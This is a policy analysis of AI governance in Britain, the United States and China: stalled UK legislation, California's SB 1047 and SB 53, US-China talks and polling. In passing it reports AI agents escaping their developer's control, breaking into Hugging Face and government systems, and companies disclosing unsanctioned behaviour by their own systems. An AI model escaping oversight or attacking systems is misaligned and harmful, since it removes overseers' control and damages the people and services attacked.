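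A trained model's weights fit on a few disks, so treaty inspectors would have as much trouble finding them as finding a vial of anthrax. Inspectors would therefore have to detect dangerous work during training. Governments would also give up more by limiting AI than they did by banning nerve gas, which had no commercial value.

### China's own rules

China regulates AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a service to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, models should refuse at least 95% of the test questions they're not supposed to answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. No American or British law yet requires a comparable assessment before a chatbot's release.

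Much of what the assessors look for is political, including content that might undermine the state. The 2023 measures also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they largely wouldn't cover a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory, and nor would most Western laws. Chinese officials have recognised that more is needed. Castillo and Chan quote the head of the Ministry of State Security calling for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". This counts against the claim that Beijing will always choose speed over control, though it doesn't show that China would accept inspections.

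### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

In *We must pace the frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months if researchers didn't agree to slow down. Others in the industry had been moving toward the same position. By late July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

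Amodei wrote that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to keep refusing to sell China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

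There is a reasonable argument for combining the two requests, since a country that is a year ahead of its rival can spend six months on safety without falling behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had already called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead. But the lead protects people only if the leader uses it to slow down, and Anthropic itself was speeding up when Amodei wrote.

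Amodei's plan asks China to slow down and accept second place, with no assurance about what the winner would do. Measures that Americans regard as defensive may therefore convince Chinese leaders to race harder. Chip controls don't rule out an agreement, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout their arms talks. But Beijing would need something in return, and Washington could offer to relax some controls in exchange for inspections. The plan would be more persuasive if it included such a trade.

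### Summits and talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments have met regularly to discuss AI since November 2023, but no summit has created an inspectorate or binding limits. At the first, at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had wanted Britain to invite as many countries as possible, but also to set up a separate forum in which democracies could protect one another. The Seoul summit produced promises from companies, and later summits focused more on the economic benefits of AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. India's summit a year later was about AI's "impact".

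Talks between the United States and China have become more important because the two countries have most of the frontier developers. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the White House did not define an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not drift towards "global governance". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs but said some experts considered the steps important.

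A warning channel could save lives even without limits on AI. If an American company's agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack, and a prompt explanation could stop it from retaliating. But Washington can't warn anyone about an escape like the one at OpenAI in July if the company notices it late or doesn't have to report it. The channel therefore depends on each country's monitoring and reporting rules.

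Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's broader call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

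Bessent described the military agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering "major" operations. The second description would leave out many smaller strikes. Neither country can easily check whether the other is complying, because a human who approves a strike in two seconds leaves much the same record as one who studies it for an hour. But neither country gains much by letting a machine start a war by mistake, so they may keep the agreement without inspections.

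### Britain's year in charge of the G20

In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to build a "coalition of the willing" and seek an international agreement on superintelligence during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Later that month, Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

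On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. These aims are too general for an inspector to test a country against. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

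The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. The United States has already asked it not to govern AI. Britain might still get members to agree on what counts as an incident or how to run a test, since the United States and China have both shown interest in those subjects. If the United States blocks even that, Britain and other willing countries could adopt the standards themselves and require any developer that wants to sell in their markets to meet them.

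The British government intends to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The race argument, that regulation might lose the United States its lead over China, gives Britain little reason to wait because it has no such lead. Britain does risk driving away Google DeepMind's researchers if its rules are much stricter than America's, and it can't regulate most frontier training by itself. Those are reasons to choose rules that it can adopt and enforce without another country's permission, such as requiring companies that sell in Britain to report incidents.

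## How the argument has shaped policy in Britain and the United States

Britain has postponed binding rules on the most powerful AI models several times, most recently when Burnham decided to seek international agreement first. Labour promised the rules in 2024, but no government has yet published a bill to create them. The US Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI either, although three American states have. In both countries, politicians have acted more readily in response to hacking incidents, harm to children and the prospect of investment than to forecasts of mass death.

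### An institute instead of a law

Rishi Sunak's government published its AI white paper in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT. Ministers left AI to existing regulators and gave them principles but no new powers, because they feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation.

Two months later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Security Institute (AISI) to that meeting. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that "was surprising even to them".

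Their warnings persuaded him to pay for expertise but not to legislate. In a speech that October he asked how Britain could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". This was a fair objection to setting detailed safety standards, since nobody knew which tests to require, but a weaker one to giving AISI a legal right to examine models, which Parliament could have done without choosing the tests. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once the risks were better understood.

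### The bill that ministers never published

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government's first King's Speech, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, mentioned such legislation, but the list of bills did not include it. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a blog post by oliritchie, was still urging the party to keep its promise two years after the election.

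Ministers repeated the promise in January 2025. The Guardian reported that they had in mind a short bill requiring companies to give AISI their largest models for testing. That month they also accepted Matt Clifford's 50-point plan to attract AI investment and spread the use of AI.

The two aims soon came into conflict. Donald Trump returned to office that January, and in February his vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at the Paris summit. Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with Washington and were worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The report is not conclusive because it relied on unnamed Labour sources, but later events are consistent with it. In September 2025 the government celebrated £31 billion of promised investment from American technology companies.

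Copyright caused a further delay. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, decided to replace the short bill with a comprehensive one that would also settle how AI companies may use writers' and artists' work. The narrow testing power therefore had to wait for agreement on copyright, a much more contentious subject. Kyle moved to another department that autumn. His successor, Liz Kendall, did not commit to an AI bill, and ministers never introduced one.

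### The debates of December 2025 and January 2026

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on 10 December 2025 about AI's potential to "directly harm or kill people". In his speech, which Parallel Parliament (2025) republishes from the official record, he argued that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies" and that AISI's work depended on companies' goodwill. He asked for a cross-party AI bill.

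The sandwich comparison is memorable but unfair in one respect, because food inspectors know which bacteria to look for and at what temperature they grow, while AI inspectors have no comparable list. Mohamed's point about goodwill was stronger because it concerned a specific power that the state lacked and Parliament could grant.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had worked for Ofcom, the communications regulator, when Britain chose not to regulate the internet so as to encourage innovation. She argued that a few large companies took over anyway, and the public got neither the variety nor the safety it might have wanted. If she is right, a government that avoids regulation to encourage innovation may end up with less innovation and less safety. But the internet produced many new businesses before it consolidated, and she did not show that early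 rules would have kept the market open.

She also gave the main argument against new legislation, that British law already applies to AI. Kendall had assured her committee the week before that she would legislate wherever needed. The government's usual position then was that existing regulators should govern most AI at the point of use. This approach, like the Australian inquiry's focus on uses, doesn't cover an AI agent that causes harm during its developer's own tests.

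The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence the next month. In the first, Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to seek an international ban. He thought there might be only five years to act, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief.

A peer who began "from a position of some scepticism" gave him the best reply. She said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and that a growing number of experts doubted language models could reach it without a physical body. She was more worried about dependence on fragile systems, and described a power cut in Berlin days earlier that had hit 45,000 households and four hospitals. Her warning about dependence has held up well. Her doubts about language models are less reassuring now, because the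 agents that broke into Hugging Face six months later did so without physical bodies.

A Conservative peer criticised the government for a different reason. He complained that companies had been told to expect binding rules and had then heard nothing, so they could neither prepare for regulation nor rule it out. In his view, the delay was discouraging the investment it was supposed to protect. Another peer asked whether British data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. Britain could require these without any other country's agreement.

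Campaigners helped bring these arguments to Parliament. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier AI development, for helping to prepare the debate. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for support with his speech, and another peer cited its briefings. This explains why several speakers used the same quotations. That does not make the quotations wrong, but speeches that draw on the same briefing are not independent judgements.

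### A ban that the government says it already has

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the argument moved from hypothetical systems to real ones. On 8 September Alex Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a new law, to introduce his bill to ban superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, the letter that more than 70 MPs and peers sent Burnham that month also backed the bill, and its signatories included 15 former ministers. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

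Burnham faced questions in the Commons the same month, after Evan Hubinger warned about extinction. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes Burnham as acknowledging "risks to national security". MPs had also reduced the danger to one of national security in 2023, and this narrower view suits a government that wants to respond with cyber defences rather than a ban.

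Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But at the Labour conference he said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary power and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) examined this claim in detail in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

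A shortage of electricity is not a ban, and it would end if the government succeeded in attracting data centres. The copyright argument is only slightly stronger. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position, because developers can lawfully train on material they own or have licensed. Using other people's work without permission usually leads to a civil claim rather than a prosecution. British copyright law also does little to restrict models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

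Narayan's better argument was that a British ban would not stop foreign companies. Yet the government was also slow to join other countries. By 22 September, it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control and for mandatory pre-release requirements, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026).

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills come after other backbench bills on Fridays, and if time runs out, one MP can block them by calling out "object". The bill evidently got no debate that day. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate that Davies (2026) described, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, as the first on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber.

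Ben Lake planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for limits on "runaway machine intelligence". He had prepared a similar case for 26 October, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). His argument relied more on events than on forecasts. AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and four leading companies had disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by their own systems. However, backbench debates do not bind ministers, and a bill without government support almost never becomes law.

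### The letter of 29 November

On 20 November the government replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, six days late. According to Business Quarter, the reply stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. This is close to the position in the 2023 white paper, published two prime ministers earlier. It does not address the committee's main objection, that those regulators cannot test a system before release or block it.

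Nine days later AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told the Prime Minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

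On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs. He added that the prospect of AI building better AI without human help had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes that phrase to AISI, but the transcript Byrne published shows the comment was Burnham's own. The directors had called the matter highly uncertain, so Burnham was more definite than his advisers, although he had previously said much less than the campaigners wanted.

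He said he had changed his mind because of the letter and his conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him that "intervention is needed". Two days before, he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, two of the three men who had alarmed Sunak in 2023. He also cited the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Organisations may have become better at recognising such attacks, so the true increase could be smaller. But one of the latest attacks had taken services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which made it hard for ministers to treat the threat as speculation.

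The government responded quickly where it needed only money or administrative action. Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chaired, and ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models and protecting public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not yet cover government services like the ones the attackers had just disrupted, and ministers promised only to review whether it should.

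Burnham gave no date for an AI bill. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept his principles, given how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment, Burnham pointed to his conversations with them. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) suggests that the Prime Minister's timetable could still change dramatically. Two days after the hearing, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks. The government has until January to respond formally to Byrne's committee.

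### An American order that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed the first major American measure on frontier AI, an executive order, in October 2023, after hearing from scientists and company leaders for months. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries. The order used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and share the results of safety tests.

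Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had said it hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas. Trump's view of AI risk is hard to separate from his wish to undo Biden's work. The repeal was easy because Congress had never turned the duty into a law, so a president could end it alone.

Within 17 months the same administration was restricting models itself. Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, which gave officials a danger they could demonstrate to banks and intelligence agencies. The threat of hacking seems to have persuaded the administration to act after warnings of extinction had failed to. The White House has also created a Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike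 Rounds, a Republican, have urged it to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

### California's veto and the weaker law that followed

While the federal government relied on executive orders, the California state senator Scott Wiener tried to pass a law. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, undergo annual audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care contributed to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

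Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. After amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, and OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The legislature passed the bill by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Both are reasonable criticisms of a compute threshold, but exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and also applies whatever the setting. His stated objections therefore cannot fully explain the veto.

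SB 53 placed a lighter burden on companies than the vetoed bill. It kept the duty to publish safety plans but dropped compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes. An expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto recommended greater transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. The evidence of danger had grown in the meantime, but the new bill was weaker, which suggests that Newsom gave more weight to industry opposition and the fear of losing a valuable industry than to the level of risk.

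Wiener's supporters could still call SB 1047 a success, because without it legislators would have had less reason to accept SB 53 as a compromise, and New York and Illinois would have had no Californian law to copy. But a company that had contributed to a mass killing would find SB 53's maximum penalty trivial.

### Whether states may regulate at all

State laws led the industry to seek federal pre-emption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

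Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Opponents replied that Congress would remove state protections without supplying any of its own. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the final effort to remove the moratorium, was concerned about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. People worried about catastrophic risk also opposed the measure, but they could not have produced the 99 Senate votes to remove it by themselves.

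In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the states' laws would stay in force unless a court or Congress acted.

The industry's argument is sound in principle, because a developer normally releases the same model in every state. But the cost of complying with several frontier laws has been modest so far, because California, New York and Illinois have copied one another's definitions. A single federal standard would be an improvement if it were at least as strong as these state laws. In September 2026 the coalition behind ARI's letter asked the Senate not to give up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Hashim and colleagues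 found that none of the three main frontier bills in Congress would override a stronger state law.

### Resignations and the midterm elections

By the autumn of 2026, demands for federal action were based on two kinds of evidence, and the ARI coalition cited both: "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the message behind the Sanders–Casar ban as "you hit the brakes". Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic then brought the fear of extinction to a much larger audience.

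*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies.

Resignations are good evidence that informed people are worried and don't trust their managers. They are weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because an employee who leaves on principle was probably more worried than colleagues to begin with. If the most cautious staff leave, fewer people inside the companies will notice a warning sign, a problem that Bengio's advice makes worse, and the law protects only some of those who remain.

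On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These issues have much more to do with ordinary life than with mass death. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

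After the result, Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda from January 2027. But Trump can veto any bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature, so it may learn more about AI companies before it can regulate them, as the House learned about Boeing from the company's internal records.

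### Polls and campaign money

Voters in both countries say they want AI regulated, though the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Whether the law should make developers prove that AI systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |
| The same poll | Whether to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
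| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, Britain, 2025 | What would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% chose laws and regulation |
| Gallup, United States, spring 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute, California, summer 2024 | Whether they supported SB 1047, described as requiring safety tests and making careless developers liable for catastrophes | 59–70% in favour in three polls |
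| California Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | Whether they supported SB 1047, described as creating a new agency, fining small start-ups and perhaps driving jobs away | 28% in favour, 46% against |

The last two rows are about the same bill, SB 1047. Most respondents had probably never heard of it, so they were judging the pollster's description, and both organisations had a position to promote. The Chamber's wording was the worse of the two, because the bill's cost threshold exempted small start-ups. Gallup's question is the most useful, because people chose the rules even when told that this could mean slower AI development. But people who favour slower AI in a survey may not vote on it, and the midterm results suggest that few did.

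American campaign groups can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose what it considers excessive regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Donors on both sides have a stake in the outcome, since rules that OpenAI dislikes may cost Anthropic less. Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly in November and the safety groups did well. That doesn't prove the industry's money was wasted, because the Democrats were winning widely for other reasons.

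British law caps election spending, so campaigners there concentrate on persuading people already in Parliament. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had joined ControlAI's call for binding rules. The leaders of AI companies have had easier access, and can telephone the Prime Minister.

### What the two countries share, and where they differ

In both countries, warnings of catastrophe have helped start policies, but the policies ended up narrower than the warnings. After hearing that AI might threaten national security, Sunak created an institute with no power to compel anyone. California's legislators tried to make developers liable for mass casualties but ended up with a disclosure law. At each stage, the companies that gave the warnings could also offer or withhold investment, and politicians found it easier to accept their evidence than to impose costs on them.

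Security incidents have overcome some of that reluctance because they leave victims and records. Mythos's discoveries changed the Trump administration's approach, and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions helped to change Burnham's. But a government that waits for incidents before acting will be unprepared for dangers that come without a smaller incident first.

The countries differ most in who can block a law. A British prime minister with a majority controls the parliamentary timetable, so Sobel's bill had little chance without Burnham's support. Britain still has no law because the government has chosen not to pass one. In the United States, Congress and the president can each block the other, but neither could stop California from acting first. So American developers have legal duties that Britain has not imposed, even though Britain set up its testing institute before California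 passed its law.

They also have different reasons to hesitate. American leaders fear losing their lead to China, while British leaders fear losing investment and access to models over which Washington has the final say. Burnham does not have to call a general election until 2029 and could pass a testing law well before then. To pass one in the United States, the new Democratic majority in Congress will need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
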